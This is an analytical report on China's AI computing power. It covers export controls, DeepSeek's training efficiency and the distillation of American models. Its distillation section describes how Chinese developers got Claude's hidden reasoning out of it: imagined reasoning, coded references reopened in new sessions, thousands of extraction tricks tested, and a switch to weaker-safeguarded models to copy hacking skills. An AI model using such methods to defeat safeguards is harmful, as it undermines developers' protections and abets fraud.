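Even if the controls speed up Chinese production, they increase China's total computing power only if the extra chips provide more of it than the lost imports would have. If China could have bought 10 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would have received 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times Huawei's expected production. The controls would therefore reduce China's supply this year even if Huawei would have made no chips without them. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the controls should remain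 because Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. The balance could change in the 2030s, when Huawei hopes to stack logic dies, but an approval-bound developer's lead depends much more on the next few years.

### Adding up the channels

ChinaTalk adds up the four sources of computing power as follows. The ranges are its 90 per cent confidence intervals, except for rentals, where it gives no confidence level.

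| Channel | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, came next with about 70,000, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. Using Epoch's smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise the total available to Chinese developers to about 3 million.

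The total range's lower and upper limits match the sums of the four channels' lower and upper limits. All four estimates are unlikely to be too low or too high at once, so this method makes the range too wide. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4 million. But the extra width partly makes up for the rental range being too narrow.

ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing power from demand, without sharing numbers between the two authors beforehand. It added up the needs of chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and found that running models would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Assuming that deployed chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, China would need 431,000 of them. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20 per cent of the whole fleet is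 in use at a given moment, because other chips are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

Changing that 20 per cent to 10 or 30 gives 5.6 or 1.9 million.

The demand estimate closely matches the supply estimate, but the method behind it seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs, and dividing it by the share of all chips in use adds them again. The number of busy chips would be the 237,000 running models plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing that total by 20 per cent gives only 1.4 million, and reaching 2.8 million would require a utilisation rate of about 10 per cent. The demand estimate therefore supports a total in the low millions but does little to confirm 2.8 million.

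Estimates of China's share of world compute differ mainly in what they count.

| Measure | China's share | Chips rented abroad | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% | No | No |
| Location, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | About 10% | No | If customs records show them |
| Access (ChinaTalk) | 14% | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI's 10 per cent comes from customs records and estimates of domestic production, and the same method puts 72 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States. Epoch AI counts chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts towards Malaysia, whereas ChinaTalk counts it towards China. Without rentals, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 per cent of the 20 million it uses as the world total, which roughly matches Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to what Beijing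 could keep using after an American cut-off, while ChinaTalk's total with rentals better describes what Chinese developers could use before the November rule.

### How much China is adding in 2026

Domestic production is the largest clear addition to Chinese developers' computing power in 2026. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI chip output, so 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei imply about 1.1 million from all Chinese designers. Even if Nvidia delivered 10 per cent of the orders for its RTX PRO 5500 cards, they would add fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents, because each card must have less than a third of an H100's computing power to stay under the export limit. The H200s known to have reached the mainland add only tens of thousands more.

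These sources add roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, the additions would total about 1.8 million and double the stock inside China. These figures exclude new smuggling.

China's share of world compute would probably still fall, because Nvidia alone is adding more compute in 2026 than ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. To keep a 14 per cent share, Chinese companies would need 14 per cent of that growth, or another 3.2 million H100-equivalents.

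A year of Chinese chip production at the 2026 rate could match the total computing power of every rented chip, if access to them were lost. But the rented chips are mostly Nvidia's and suitable for training, while more than 40 per cent of Huawei's output lacks high-bandwidth memory. Huawei is also using up its stockpile of foreign memory to reach this output, so it may struggle to make as much in 2027.

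## DeepSeek and the falling computing cost of a given capability

Developers that cannot get more chips can look for ways to use fewer. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported training it for $5.6 million on 2,048 H800s, chips whose connections to one another Nvidia had slowed for the Chinese market. On many tests V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. V3's methods let a developer reach a given capability with fewer chips, but developers with many chips can use the same methods to go further, so the many commentators who concluded that export controls had failed went too far.

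### How V3 saves computing power

In an ordinary "dense" language model, every parameter helps process every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 671 billion parameters sit in small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of these for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a hardware paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that each token goes to one expert shared by all tokens and to 8 of 256 others, so only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5 per cent, are active for any one token. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model.

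Routers tend to favour a few experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. DeepSeek corrects this by adding a small bias to each expert's score. It lowers the bias when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused.

V3 also needs less memory to keep track of a conversation. To generate the next token, a model uses two sets of numbers, "keys" and "values", for every earlier token, and the chip stores them so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. V3 compresses both into one shorter set and stores that instead. This takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 405B. At V3's maximum length of 128,000 tokens, the total is 9 gigabytes instead of 66, and the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A chip can then serve more long conversations at once, so this technique mainly helps with running the model.

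Training in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones doubles a chip's theoretical speed and halves the memory each number takes up, but it is less precise. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so a single very large value can force the scale up until small values round to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 values its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group. The H800 also rounds too aggressively when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products. In a test with 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 per cent. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to more precise hardware after every 128 products. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that, in trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

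The H800's slow links were a bigger problem for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Moving tokens took about as long as calculating with them, so chips that alternated between the two would have sat idle for about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which each chip calculates on one batch of tokens while it sends and receives another, so nearly all the communication happens during calculation.

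The engineers also designed the model around the links. During training, they avoided the common method of splitting individual layers across chips, which needs very fast links inside each server. They gave every eight-chip server eight network cards and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, when it might otherwise have had to go to eight. A token crosses the slow network once per server, then travels over the faster links inside the server to the right chips. These workarounds leave less capacity for calculation, since up to 20 of an H800's 132 processing blocks handle communication during training.

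### What the training run used and what it cost

A standard approximation for training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, every active parameter takes about two operations to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

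This is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4 used earlier. The formula leaves out some of the computation for processing earlier tokens. Using Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token instead gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the approximation is good enough for comparing models.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800-hours for this stage. Each chip therefore did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, or 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak, compared with the 30 per cent assumed for GPT-4. DeepSeek's engineers kept their restricted chips about as busy as an American developer would have kept unrestricted ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V3's successor, helps explain how. For the larger V4 model, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep communication from slowing 6.1 trillion operations a second. By that ratio, a chip working at V3's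 average speed needs about 56 gigabytes a second, far less than the H800's 400. The original limit on link speed probably made more work for DeepSeek's engineers than it slowed training.

Extending V3 to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

The GPT-4 estimate of $105 million is 19 times the figure for V3, but much of the difference comes from its assumed price of $5.60 per chip-hour, which is 2.8 times DeepSeek's rate. By that estimate, GPT-4 took less than seven times as many chip-hours as V3, and nearly all of that difference comes from V3 needing fewer operations.

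The $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent chips for the final run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei cites reports, which he cautions may be wrong, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price, V3's 2,048 chips alone would cost around $40 million. If the reports are right, all 50,000 chips could have supplied V3's chip-hours in 56 hours, so the final run used a tiny part of DeepSeek's computing power.

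The $5.6 million figure is a fair measure of what it costs to repeat V3's training run once somebody has worked out how. The higher figures are better for estimating how many new competitors might appear, because a company that starts with $5.6 million and no research team will not produce V3.

### How DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model

DeepSeek built R1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem, and samples 16 attempts. A simple program scores each attempt for correctness and format. The method then compares each score with the rest of its group:

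advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. The usual alternative is to train a second model to predict how well each attempt will do. Comparing attempts with one another avoids that extra computation.

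DeepSeek first applied this to V3's pre-trained base without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Its chains of reasoning also grew longer, but they were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It next trained the model on a selection of good outputs, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

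DeepSeek published the cost of training R1 eight months later in the journal *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it was $294,000, including R1-Zero, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create training data, for a total of about 147,000 chip-hours, again at $2 each. Like V3's figure, the $294,000 omits earlier experiments.

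Amodei had predicted that R1 would be cheap. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so no developer had yet spent much on it, and raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models for a while, provided they had a strong base model. He expected this period to end quickly as leading developers raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. On this account, R1 was cheap because of when DeepSeek built it, so its price is a poor guide to what the next reasoning model would cost.

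### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

DeepSeek's results can be read as evidence that the export controls failed. American officials wanted to keep Chinese developers away from the frontier, and DeepSeek got close to it with about 2,000 deliberately weakened chips. Smugglers have filled single orders larger than that, and overseas data centres have rented out clusters many times more powerful. If so few chips are enough, officials would have to block almost all smuggling and overseas rentals to keep a skilled team from the frontier. R1 also appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, so the controls had not delayed Chinese developers much in building reasoning models.

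Some critics add that scarcity forced DeepSeek to be inventive, which would mean that the controls created a stronger competitor. DeepSeek did adopt the four-server restriction in direct response to the H800's links. But the larger savings came from the sparse use of experts and the compressed memory, which save resources on any chip and would have been worth pursuing without the controls. DeepSeek had already used both in V2, V3's predecessor. Amodei also denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

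A stronger objection to the claim that export controls failed is that Nvidia sold the H800 to China lawfully until October 2023. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips that the 2022 rule allowed, and most of the blame belongs to the gap in that rule. Amodei thinks DeepSeek's H800s probably arrived before the ban. He also says that any H100s it has must have been smuggled, since the United States never allowed their sale to China. Nvidia, however, described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with export controls.

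Amodei mainly argues that V3 was no cheaper to train than people should have expected. He guesses that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold each year. The American models that V3 resembled were up to a year older, and he considers V3 about a factor of two worse. A model of V3's quality trained at the end of 2024 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei puts the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". V3 would be on the trend if Sonnet cost $45 million and slightly behind it if Sonnet cost $30 million.

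Amodei's argument depends heavily on the rate of improvement he assumes. In 2020, his own team estimated that better algorithms brought a 1.68-fold improvement each year. At that rate, and taking the $45 million figure for Sonnet, V3 should have cost about $13 million, so DeepSeek would have spent less than half of what the trend predicted. Amodei's factor of two for quality is also a guess, and his company competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for tighter controls. His argument shows that V3 could have fit the existing trend, but it doesn't establish how good DeepSeek's engineering was.

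In July 2024, before V3 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He might have said so to excuse weaker results, but his engineers later gave a specific example. Zhao and colleagues describe a network that could connect 16,384 chips, on which DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

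Defenders of the controls cannot fully rely on all of these points at once. Amodei also argues that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, because 50,000 chips would have been within a factor of two or three of what those companies had. If he is right, the controls had barely taken effect when DeepSeek trained V3, so its success cannot show that controls fail once they take effect. Liang's complaint is consistent with this only if the shortage was about to matter for larger models. V3 is therefore weak evidence for or against the controls, and a model from 2026 provides a better test.

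### V4 as a test

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes it as DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3, which was the basis for all the company's models in between. V4 comes in two sizes. Training compute in this table comes from the formula above.

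| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Relative to V3 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.95 |

V4-Pro used about three times as much training compute as V3, which came out 16 months earlier. If DeepSeek had followed the long-run trend for notable models, a doubling every six months, V4-Pro would have used more than six times as much. Its total is still less than half the estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The formula covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the compute DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of training since R1.

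This slow growth is consistent with a chip shortage, and DeepSeek cited limited high-end computing capacity when it released V4. But the shortage probably limited DeepSeek's other work more than the final training run. At V3's speed, V4-Pro would need about 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025 could do that in a week. DeepSeek could have done a much bigger run unless it needed most of those chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving its users. It may also have kept V4 small by choice, since a model with fewer active parameters takes less computing every time someone uses it.

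DeepSeek put much of its effort into reducing the computation and memory needed to run its models. Some of V4-Pro's layers merge every four earlier tokens into one stored entry and consult only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and consult all the entries. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer has 250,000 entries to choose from, and the second has about 7,800 to read. At that length, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent as many operations per token as V3.2, the last major version of V3, and 10 per cent as much memory for earlier tokens.

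The savings have continued. Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026) reports that an October update to V4.1-Flash cut the cost of an AI agent task from 3.3 to 1.3 yuan. The update improved coding but made no clear difference to general reasoning. V4.1-Flash stores about 890 bytes per token, roughly 1/79 as much as V3.

Even so, DeepSeek ran short of compute. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November DeepSeek cut off long conversations for non-paying users and limited their daily use. V4 had reduced the compute needed for long conversations, but demand for tokens grew faster than the compute needed per token fell.

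DeepSeek now hopes to get around the shortage by using Chinese chips. Liang told investors that training on more of them was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek plans to start pre-training a frontier model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT no earlier than the end of 2026 and expects the full results in 2028 at the earliest. This conflicts with the Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had no plans to train on its large Huawei cluster, though the company could be buying separate chips for training. *SLAI T-Rex* reports success on Huawei chips only for the post-training of V4, so pre-training on them remains risky.

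It is much harder to argue that DeepSeek lawfully bought the chips for V4 before a ban. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) examined the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers. Developers set a model's parameters to random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. The investigators searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce those traces. Six models released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the H100's generation. The investigators confirmed the match for V4-Flash on real Blackwell chips.

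The match shows which chips created the initial numbers. It is evidence, but not proof, that DeepSeek also used Blackwells for the training. It also does not prove smuggling, because a Chinese developer could lawfully rent Blackwells abroad at the time. If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwells, the model shows what a developer can do with some access to controlled chips, and anyone judging from it would overestimate what efficient methods can do without them.

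### Why efficiency helps both the restricted and the well supplied

Pilz, Heim and Brown's 2023 model, introduced earlier, explains why cheap training need not bring a restricted developer closer to the leader. It describes a model's performance as

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment)),

where *f*ₕ converts money into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ, and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Either improvement produces both the access effect, which brings a fixed level of performance within reach of more developers, and a "performance effect", which gives each developer a better model for the same money.

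Suppose a leading developer has ten times as much compute as a restricted one, and a new method doubles the effective compute of both. The restricted developer can now build models that it couldn't before, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. The ratio changes only if the method helps one of them more than the other, or if one of them acquires more chips.

DeepSeek's models illustrate both effects. The company ran 24 tests comparing the pre-trained versions of V3.2 and the two V4 models. Here are the results from five of those tests.

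| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 tests, with about a quarter less training compute than V3 and about a third as many active parameters. This is the access effect, although a saving of a quarter in 16 months looks small beside Amodei's fourfold annual rate. That saving understates the improvement, because V4-Flash was better on most tests and V3.2 had received further training on top of V3's. Much of the gain also went into reducing the compute needed to run the model. DeepSeek made the model smaller and trained it on more than twice as many tokens, which takes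 extra training compute.

V4-Pro shows the performance effect. It used almost four times as much compute as V4-Flash with largely the same methods, and it scored 55 on factual recall, compared with 30 for V4-Flash. On MMLU it scored less than two points higher, because V4-Flash was already close to the maximum. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* identifies such ceilings as a way for smaller developers to catch up, because extra chips stop helping once the leader cannot improve on a task. A limit on chips therefore protects a lead best on tasks where models still have much room to improve.

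The model also allows for unequal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues expected well-funded developers to discover more of them and keep them secret, which would widen their lead. DeepSeek, however, published its methods in detail. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any they had not already found and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars. A restricted developer that publishes its methods gives up the one advantage it could have had over a better-supplied rival. It may still benefit by attracting users and researchers, and it can learn by copying from stronger American models.

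### How fast algorithms improve, and at what scale

Measured annual rates of improvement differ by more than a factor of two. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They also report a company's 2022 claim that it could match GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, for a tenth of the original price. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates a halving time of about eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. The last column of the table shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to match the leader's current capabilities if the developer's compute never grew.

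| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020 | 1.68 times | 53 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 30 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Price of matching GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 3.2 times | 24 months |
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 4 times | 20 months |

The GPT-3 figure includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, and Amodei's guess may too. None of the estimates covers 2026. They suggest that a restricted developer relying on efficiency gains alone would need roughly two to four years to reach the leader's current capability, while the leader keeps advancing. A real competitor would probably need less time, because it would also add chips and copy from stronger models.

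All of these times assume that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and added estimates for those they had not tested. This explained a gain in efficiency of less than 100-fold, whereas earlier work had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. They then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to frontier scale, they could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

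If that is right, the best-supplied developers have gained much more from new algorithms than small ones have. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate a developer would need more than five years to make up a tenfold shortfall in compute. The result applies less clearly to DeepSeek, whose training runs are large by historical standards. Gundlach and colleagues also found that many other innovations helped about equally at every size they tested. DeepSeek tests its techniques on small models before using them in a full run, which works only if the gains carry over to the larger model.

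A method whose benefit appears only at large scale is harder for a restricted developer to discover, because it looks useless in small experiments. The developer can adopt the method once someone else publishes it, but will gain less from it until it has enough chips for a large run. Limits on chips could therefore slow a competitor's algorithms as well as its training. How much depends on whether the next important methods resemble the transformer or DeepSeek's 8-bit training, and nobody can yet tell that in advance.

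## Distillation and open-weight models

A developer short of chips can also learn from models that better-supplied rivals have trained. In distillation, it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges with its Claude models between March and July 2026 to five Chinese companies. Distillation probably reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but the follower still has to do much of the training itself. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give near-frontier AI even to people who could never train it.

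### How a developer learns from another model

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet don't reveal those probabilities, so an outside developer can only collect text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 model, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the student then learns to predict that text, much as it learned earlier from ordinary documents. Engineers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.

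The most useful text for distillation is the reasoning a model works through before it answers, which American developers now mostly hide. Distillers therefore try to trick the model into revealing it. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Claude also returned coded references to its hidden reasoning so that it could look the reasoning up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek later extracted the reasoning more directly by saving these references, opening new sessions and getting Claude to turn them back into full text.

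A stronger model can also grade answers, write practice problems and clean up training data. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, used most of its Claude traffic in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

### What distillation saves and what it cannot supply

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin, and the saving varies with the test. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and far larger on competition mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62 per cent on GPQA, compared with 72 for R1, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34. A distilled model can therefore be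 somewhat smaller than the model it was trained on, but its performance drops a lot if it is much smaller.

Distillation requires only a modest amount of text, about 4 billion tokens in the case of R1. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. At Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost about $4 million to $10 million, roughly as much as V3's final training run. The actual cost may have been lower, because Anthropic says that the resellers behind such campaigns often use stolen cards and credentials.

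Anthropic and its cloud suppliers provided the chips that generated all this text. Distillation is therefore another way to benefit from restricted chips without possessing them. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover distillation.

The student still needs a strong pre-trained base and, increasingly, a great deal of reinforcement learning. That stage relies on the student's own attempts at each task, which another model's attempts cannot replace. Generating these attempts takes most of the stage's computing power, and the follower must do it on its own chips. Lambert argued in his August post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers have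 seen some teachers make their students worse.

### The accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic made formal accusations of distillation in February 2026. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee that OpenAI had sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American capabilities. Anthropic named three companies and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven companies.

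| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
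| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | – |

Not all of the traffic in these counts became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. It saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but the practice would also have reduced the load on Moonshot's own chips. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so its use would barely show in Anthropic's logs.

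The US government made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He added that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*). In July the government accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026). Lambert thinks Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, probably came out too late for Moonshot to use it in training K3.

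On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also noted that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

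### Replies and other explanations

None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment. DeepSeek had earlier said that V3 learned from naturally occurring web data and that it had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*.

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusations over Kimi K3 lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

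American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from using their models' outputs this way. The example shows that the technique is common, but it doesn't refute the charge that Chinese companies used fake accounts.

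Some analysts give more credit to efficient engineering. Brendan Burke of Futurum said that scarce chips had pushed Chinese developers to cut tenfold the calculations a model needs to relate pieces of text to one another (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Engineering and distillation may both have contributed, but the engineering better explains why Chinese models are cheap to run than how they learned to use tools or write software, the skills that distillers most wanted from Claude.

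The dispute is mostly about how much Chinese progress would slow without distillation. Anthropic says this progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it competes with Chinese developers and supports tighter export controls. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation is far from the main driver of their progress and that losing it would not greatly hamper them. Lambert also doubts that distillation was crucial to their post-training.

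ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic's reports nor the federal advisory named the company. If distillation were essential, ByteDance should trail the Chinese developers that rely on it. But ByteDance has far more chips than most of them, which could hide the disadvantage of not distilling.

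### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic blocks requests that its detection systems link to distillation, bans the accounts behind them and makes suspicious users prove their identity. To make Claude's reasoning harder to copy, Anthropic now has Claude summarise it and, since Fable 5.1, has stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal the full reasoning.

Distillers have mostly worked around these defences. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. One developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic attributed about ten times as much traffic to Moonshot and DeepSeek in its September report as in February, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

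Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills from American models is the best evidence that safeguards can work. Zhipu gave up on Fable after Anthropic's protections made the results worse, but it went on distilling from the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker.

Government action has been slower. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in April that would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House promised to share information and help companies coordinate, which Lawfare judged underwhelming. In September the three agencies suggested that developers subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. That could spoil a training set, but ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation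 would also get worse answers.

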